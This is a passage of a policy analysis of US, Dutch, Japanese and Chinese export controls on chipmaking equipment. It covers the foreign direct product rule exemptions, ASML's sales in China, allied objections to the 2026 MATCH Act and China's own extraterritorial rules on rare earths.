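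Allen and Goldston report that US officials excluded South Korea because it lacked equivalent controls. Japan and the Netherlands probably would not have passed that test either. Reuters reported in 2023 that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial to its new equipment controls, and the Dutch trade minister described Dutch policy that year as neutral between countries, with each application decided individually. Because both countries were on the exempt list, neither had to show that it would refuse the same sales as Washington. Their exemption is better explained by two years of bargaining.

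### From agreement to threat

During the first Trump administration, the United States persuaded the Dutch government to hold back EUV machines, reportedly by showing Dutch leaders classified intelligence. The Dutch defence ministry came to share the US concern, concluding in an internal memo of October 2020 that further exports of advanced chip technology would make a NATO country more likely to face advanced weapons built with that technology one day.

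After the October 2022 controls, Washington wanted restrictions on more than EUV lithography machines. It reportedly reached a deal with the Netherlands and Japan in January 2023, and both governments announced new national controls in March. Japan's took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September. Both formally applied to all destinations, and a Japanese minister insisted that they were not aimed at any one country.

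Chinese companies used the delay to stock up. Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose from \$2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to \$5 billion in the same months of 2023, according to a Financial Times analysis that Allen and Goldston cite, and most of the machines came from the Netherlands and Japan.

The new controls were also narrower than the American ones. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, told the US Senate in February 2023 that the deal would not stop Dutch and Japanese citizens from supporting advanced chip production in China, would not single out Chinese companies as the Entity List does, and would not restrict supplies to China's own toolmakers. Dutch and Japanese companies could therefore sell goods and services that their American competitors could not.

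In October 2023 BIS set the de minimis threshold at zero for some DUV machines bound for advanced logic plants, unless the exporting country had the machine on its own control list. Japan had listed comparable machines that July. The Netherlands had not listed two ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, so ASML needed US licences to send them to advanced Chinese plants. On 7 September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own licences for both models, and ASML said it would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government.

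Bloomberg reported on 17 July 2024 that US officials had told allies they were considering using the FDPR if companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, kept giving China access to advanced technology. ASML's shares fell by about 11% that day. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that the planned rule would exempt the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and would affect exports from Israel, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. The December rule matched this plan almost exactly, except that it did not exempt South Korea.

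### The Russian precedent and the September 2024 rule

BIS had used such an exchange before. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, BIS wrote new versions of the FDPR for goods going to Russia and exempted countries that had committed to similar controls. A copy of the partner list on CustomsMobile dates the exemptions for Japan, the Netherlands and most other EU members to 3 March 2022. South Korea received its exemption on 10 March, after agreeing to tighten its controls, and Taiwan received one in February 2023.

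The Russian case was easier because the allies were already imposing sanctions on Russia, and exporters gave up relatively little business by complying. China, by contrast, was one of the toolmakers' largest markets, and neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government would say publicly that its controls were directed at China.

A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule of 6 September 2024 offered partner countries a milder version of the same exchange. It added quantum computers, metal 3D printers and some chipmaking equipment to the US control list, in line with controls that partner governments were adopting, but let exporters ship these goods without a licence to countries with matching controls. BIS keeps a table of which countries qualify for each item. For metal 3D printers, Italy and the United Kingdom qualified at once, Finland on 17 September, Norway on 1 November and the Netherlands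 on 2 December, the day BIS issued the equipment rule.

Each government could act without waiting for consensus at Wassenaar or adopting the whole package. Japan, for example, restricted electron microscopes for examining chips that same September, and the US rule contained a matching entry. These controls were closer to an agreement among governments than the FDPR is, though only the United States decided which countries' controls counted as matching.

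### Dutch and Japanese controls after the exemption

The Netherlands and Japan both announced tighter controls within weeks of the December rule. On 15 January 2025 the Dutch government announced that from 1 April it would require licences for more measuring and testing equipment, and for software that optimises chip production. These additions overlap with the new American entries for inspection machines and lithography software. Japan announced its own additions on 17 January, including more advanced chipmaking equipment, and they took effect in late May. It also added 42 entities to its list of foreign end users of concern.

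The timing suggests a bargain in which the allies extended their own controls and Washington exempted their companies from its rule, though no government has published such terms. The Dutch trade minister, Reinette Klever, attributed both the September and the January measures to growing security risks, and the 2020 defence memo shows that this concern was genuine. But it took repeated American pressure to turn that concern into controls on particular machines.

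Allied controls still lag behind US controls. The December 2024 rule added an entry for single-wafer cleaning machines that dry wafers with carbon dioxide. The EU did not add single-wafer cleaning machines to its common list until November 2026.

### What exempt companies could still sell

The exemption let Dutch and Japanese toolmakers keep a large, legal business in China. ASML could sell its simpler DUV machines there without a Dutch licence, and it could sell some immersion machines with one. Tokyo Electron could ship a 3B993 etching machine from Japan to a footnote 5 plant if Japanese law allowed it. Its American competitor Lam Research needed a US licence for a comparable sale, whether it shipped from the United States or from its factory in Malaysia.

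According to ASML's annual reports, its sales in China rose from €2.9 billion in 2022 to €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024, or from 14% of its revenue to 36%. In 2025 China still bought about a third of its machines by value. Tokyo Electron earned about 44% of its revenue in China in the year to March 2024, and almost half in the following quarter. For Japan's toolmakers as a whole, the share was around 50% in the first nine months of 2024, according to figures in Allen and Goldston.

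These figures do not show that the exempt companies took business from the Americans. In their 2024 financial years, Lam Research earned 42% of its revenue in China and Applied Materials, the largest American toolmaker, earned 37%. Chinese plants were buying heavily from American and foreign toolmakers alike, partly to stock up before further controls and partly to make older chips, whose production Washington had not tried to stop. In October 2025 a US congressional committee estimated that the five largest toolmakers, three of them American, made \$38 billion in sales to China in 2024, or 39% of their combined revenue.

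The exemption gave Dutch and Japanese toolmakers an advantage in sales to particular plants. A footnote 5 company could still order some machines from them that it could not get from US makers, and the maker's engineers could often service those machines. The Dutch government had reportedly begun to limit servicing as well, by declining to renew an ASML licence to maintain and supply parts for machines already in China. Members of the US Congress want to close the remaining gap through the MATCH Act, but the Dutch government considers the act's reach over ASML unacceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

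## Why do allies object to the rule, and what answers do they get?

Allies objected to American control of foreign-made goods long before the chip rules. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to delay a Soviet gas pipeline by extending US export controls to American-owned companies abroad and to more foreign goods made with American technical data. The European Community, the EU's predecessor, said the measures violated its members' sovereignty and had no basis in international law. Reagan lifted the controls that November, after talks with the allies about trade with the Soviet bloc.

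Allied governments and companies now make much the same complaint about chipmaking equipment. They add that the controls reduce their sales and may help Chinese toolmakers. The dispute reached a critical point in late 2026 over the MATCH Act, a US bill that could remove much of the exemption that the Netherlands and Japan received in December 2024.

### Sovereignty and international law

Under customary international law, a state may regulate conduct abroad only if it has a genuine connection to that conduct. *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* (2023), by Voetelink, who teaches law at the Netherlands Defence Academy, examines whether the US has such a connection to the conduct the FDPR regulates. A state may make laws for its own nationals abroad, but a machine has no nationality, regardless of the tools used to make it. Voetelink finds a better basis in the protective principle,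 which lets a state act against foreign conduct that threatens its vital interests. The usual examples are espionage and counterfeiting the state's currency.

On that basis he concludes that the FDPR is lawful in principle. The old national security version is the easiest to defend, because an adversary could use the products against the United States. For the Huawei version, he relies on the American fear that Beijing could spy through hidden access points in Huawei's network equipment. He finds the 2022 rules on AI chips and supercomputers harder to justify, since developing AI is a long way from espionage. But he thinks China's policy of using civilian technology to strengthen its armed forces could justify them.

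The 2020 rules hurt Huawei's phone business most, but the espionage argument applies better to its network equipment. A processor in a phone sold in Shanghai gives China no access to American networks.

Voetelink also criticises Washington for justifying the rules in general terms that often don't show how a particular control protects US security. He argues that a proper explanation would persuade other states better than exempting a few of them. Writing in early 2023, when few governments had objected, he warned that the others' silence could be mistaken for consent.

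The legal case against the rule has become stronger since then. Footnotes 1 and 4 cover any product made with the listed American technology, so a French company could need a US licence to sell a robot vacuum cleaner to a designated Chinese company. In a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruled in 2019 that a state may define its own essential security interests but must do so in good faith, and can't simply relabel a trade interest as a security one. In November 2025 the United States suspended its extension of the Entity List to companies owned by listed entities, as part of a deal in which China relaxed controls on rare earths. That makes the extension look like a bargaining chip, though governments sometimes trade away real security measures.

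American law may also limit the rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" and says that unilateral controls should be limited to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests. US courts prefer to read ambiguous statutes as consistent with international law, so a company could argue that Congress never authorised controls that violate it.

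A court is unlikely to settle the question. The United States no longer accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. If a government won a case at the WTO, the United States could block the ruling by appealing to a body that has no judges, because the United States has blocked their appointment. Foreign governments can't sue the United States in its own courts without its consent. A company can, but it would have to show that BIS had plainly broken a clear limit in the statute. When a Chinese textile company challenged its place on the Entity List, the federal appeals court in Washington read BIS's powers broadly (*Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo*, 2022).

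### Lost sales and unwanted American parts

ASML has told investors that China will provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026. In January it forecast total revenue of €34 billion to €39 billion for the year, which would make its Chinese sales roughly €7 billion to €8 billion. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk from the MATCH Act at up to \$9 billion, which would be nearly all of ASML's sales in China. JPMorgan expects a smaller loss, with the controls reducing ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. The Japanese toolmakers Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon would face the same restrictions.

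The FDPR also gives foreign companies a reason to avoid American suppliers. Toolmakers gain little from dropping American parts in the short run, since almost any chip in a machine brings it under the December 2024 rule. The risk to American suppliers is greater in the longer run. A manufacturer choosing between an American and a Japanese test instrument has to consider that BIS may extend the FDPR to its products years after the purchase, so the Japanese instrument may be worth choosing even if it is slightly worse.

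American toolmakers complain, by contrast, that the rule covers too few of their competitors. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that supports the MATCH Act, argues that American companies are at a disadvantage because they face tougher rules than Dutch and Japanese ones. The 2024 sales figures do not show a general loss of business to those rivals. The group proposes applying the same restrictions to everyone, which would reduce Dutch and Japanese sales without necessarily increasing American sales.

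### Do the controls slow China down?

ASML says that a forced cutoff would speed up the development of China's own chipmaking equipment and so defeat its purpose, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). ASML has an interest in saying so, but Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly under the controls. Revenue at Naura, the largest, rose from 14.7 billion yuan in 2022 to 29.8 billion in 2024. The controls gave Chinese plants a strong reason to buy from Naura, but Beijing had been subsidising the industry since well before 2022 and would probably have continued without the controls.

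Supporters of the MATCH Act see the gaps between American and allied controls as the problem. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) notes that China has imported hundreds of immersion DUV lithography machines from the Netherlands. These machines can't print the finest circuits in one pass, but a plant can get finer lines by exposing the same layer several times. Chinese chipmakers use this slow, expensive method to produce advanced logic chips.

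The machines also need constant servicing by the manufacturer's engineers. FDD Action claims that ceasing to sell the best DUV machines and to service those already in China could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete within a few years. That may be optimistic, since Chinese engineers could strip some machines for parts to keep others running. Still, unlike a ban on new sales, a servicing ban would affect machines that China has already stockpiled.

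Both sides are probably right, but about different machines. A ban hurts China most where it has no good substitute, as with immersion lithography. If a Chinese product is almost good enough, a ban gives its maker customers who would otherwise have bought a foreign machine.

### What the MATCH Act would require

Members of both parties introduced versions of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* in the House and the Senate in April 2026. The U.S. Senate's version, S. 4281 (2026), calls a diplomatic agreement "the best and most sustainable path to alignment", but it also sets a deadline for reaching one.

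| Days after the bill becomes law | What the US government must do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Start talks with the other countries that make the equipment |
| 60 | List the machines and Chinese plants that the controls will cover |
| 90 | Brief Congress on which countries have not adopted the controls |
| 150 | Impose controls on US-made machines and certify whether each other country has matched them |
| Up to 240 | Certify the remaining countries, if they received a waiver |

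The bill calls these countries "allied supplier countries", but the term covers any country that makes the equipment, except China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Each must require licences, and normally refuse them, for sales of the listed machines anywhere in China. Each must also bar its companies from supplying certain Chinese plants with a much wider range of goods. Those plants include any that make advanced-node chips and all that belong to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or any Chinese toolmaker.

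After 150 days, the Commerce and State departments must certify for each country either that it has adopted controls with the same practical effect, or that diplomacy has failed and further delay would materially undermine US national security. They can postpone the decision once, by up to 90 days, if the Defense and Energy departments agree and the country is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards its own controls. They must also tell Congress what they are doing to prevent China from stockpiling in the meantime. If the bill became law on 20 December 2026, the deadline would be 19 May 2027, or 17 August with the full postponement.

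The bill requires the Commerce Department to extend US jurisdiction to equipment from any country that fails the test. It uses the criteria already in the FDPR and the de minimis rule, covering machines made with American technology, machines with any American content, and machines containing a chip presumed to have been made with American tools. BIS can currently drop that presumption by rewriting a regulation, but if the bill became law, removing it would take an act of Congress.

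The department may also restrict essential components instead of the whole machine. ASML gets many of its laser light sources from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego, so Washington could block some sales without claiming control over the Dutch part of the machine.

To sell an older immersion machine to SMIC today, ASML needs a Dutch licence but, because of the exemption, not an American one. Under the bill, if the Netherlands did not match the US controls, ASML would also need an American licence, and Commerce would refuse it. If the Dutch later adopted equivalent controls, Commerce could lift its own but would not have to. If it did lift them and the Dutch then weakened theirs, Commerce would have to restore the American controls within 60 days of finding that this had happened.

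S. 4281 is meant to exempt machines that China can already make. It generally covers equipment only if no restricted country can meet 75% of all restricted countries' combined demand with products comparable to the market leader's. A Chinese machine counts as comparable if chipmakers outside the restricted countries would be as willing to use it as the market leader's. But the bill applies this test as of the day it becomes law, so a machine would stay under control even if China caught up later. The bill also covers some equipment regardless of the test, including all immersion DUV machines.

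### Changes to the bill and its place in the defence bill

Since April, Congress has amended the bill to remove a blanket ban on cryogenic etching machines, which cut very deep holes at low temperatures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

For ASML, the most important change is to the rules on servicing. The April Senate text defined servicing to include repairs, remote diagnosis, software updates and training, and required licences for it that Commerce would normally refuse. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the version negotiated since then would require companies to get American permission to service restricted machines but would not ban it outright. How much this helps ASML depends on how often Washington grants permission. The sovereignty objection remains, since Washington would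 decide whether a Dutch company may repair its own machines.

The bill's supporters want to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House approved its version by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). That month senators put the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips into a package of amendments to their own version.

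On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed all three measures. Faisal reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures. As of 5 December, the MATCH Act was therefore likely to be in the final defence bill, but both chambers still had to vote on the bill and the president had to sign it.

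When European officials complained about the measure, the Trump White House told them only that it was an initiative of Congress, a senior European official said. The allies therefore can't settle the matter with the administration alone, which they were able to do before the December 2024 rule.

### The Dutch campaign and the European response

The Dutch government has lobbied against the MATCH Act since June 2026, arguing that export controls are a matter of national sovereignty. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen repeated this argument in Beijing on 25 November. Two days later, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and said he would raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). Ahead of a technology summit on 2 December, he called the bill "extremely unwise", according to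 People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026).

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Germany has its own industry to protect, because the optics company Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf are key suppliers to ASML.

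Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said after the meeting that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". He also said European controls were effective and there was no leakage. That doesn't really answer the main American complaint, which is about sales that European governments allow. But he offered closer coordination "on an equal footing", so the Commission objects mostly to the US imposing controls without agreement.

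Japan and South Korea appear to have said much less in public. Japan's position is that its controls are not aimed at any one country. The bill leaves some room for this, because any policy with the same practical effect would satisfy it. The South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix would keep an important exemption that lets them get equipment for plants they already own in China, but not for new ones. South Korea's toolmakers would face the same 150-day deadline as ASML.

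Some members of the Dutch parliament have called for European measures to protect companies such as ASML. One existing EU tool that could be used is the 1996 blocking statute, which forbids European companies from obeying certain foreign laws, mainly US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The Commission could propose adding the MATCH Act to it, but ASML would then have to choose between breaking European law and breaking American law. When the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, large European companies left the country despite the statute, because the American market mattered more to them.

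The EU's 2023 anti-coercion instrument puts pressure on the foreign government instead. It lets the EU respond with tariffs or limits on access to public contracts when another country uses or threatens trade measures to force a policy change. The MATCH Act's deadline fits that description quite well. But using the instrument would require a qualified majority of member states and could start a much larger trade dispute over one company's exports.

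### China's own extraterritorial rules

China has condemned the MATCH Act too. In July its embassy in Washington warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Beijing has also been building its own legal tools.

Since 2021, China's commerce ministry has been able to forbid companies in China from complying with foreign laws it considers unjustified. A Chinese company that loses business because someone complied anyway can sue for compensation. In 2026 the government added regulations against foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction. Under these rules, ASML's Chinese subsidiary could face legal trouble in China if it refused to service a machine on US orders.

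China has also written its own version of the FDPR. In October 2025 the commerce ministry announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods from one foreign country to another if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. The rule also covered goods made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, refining or making magnets from rare earths. For the \$100 machine, the threshold would be:

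0.10 ÷ 100 = 0.1%

Ten cents' worth of Chinese rare earths in a product's magnets could be enough to require a Chinese export licence. China's commerce ministry planned to review applications case by case for goods used to make logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or to make the equipment that produces those chips.

These provisions were due to take effect on 1 December 2025. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, China suspended them until 10 November 2026. Unless China has extended the suspension, a Dutch toolmaker may now need a Chinese licence to ship a machine to Taiwan.
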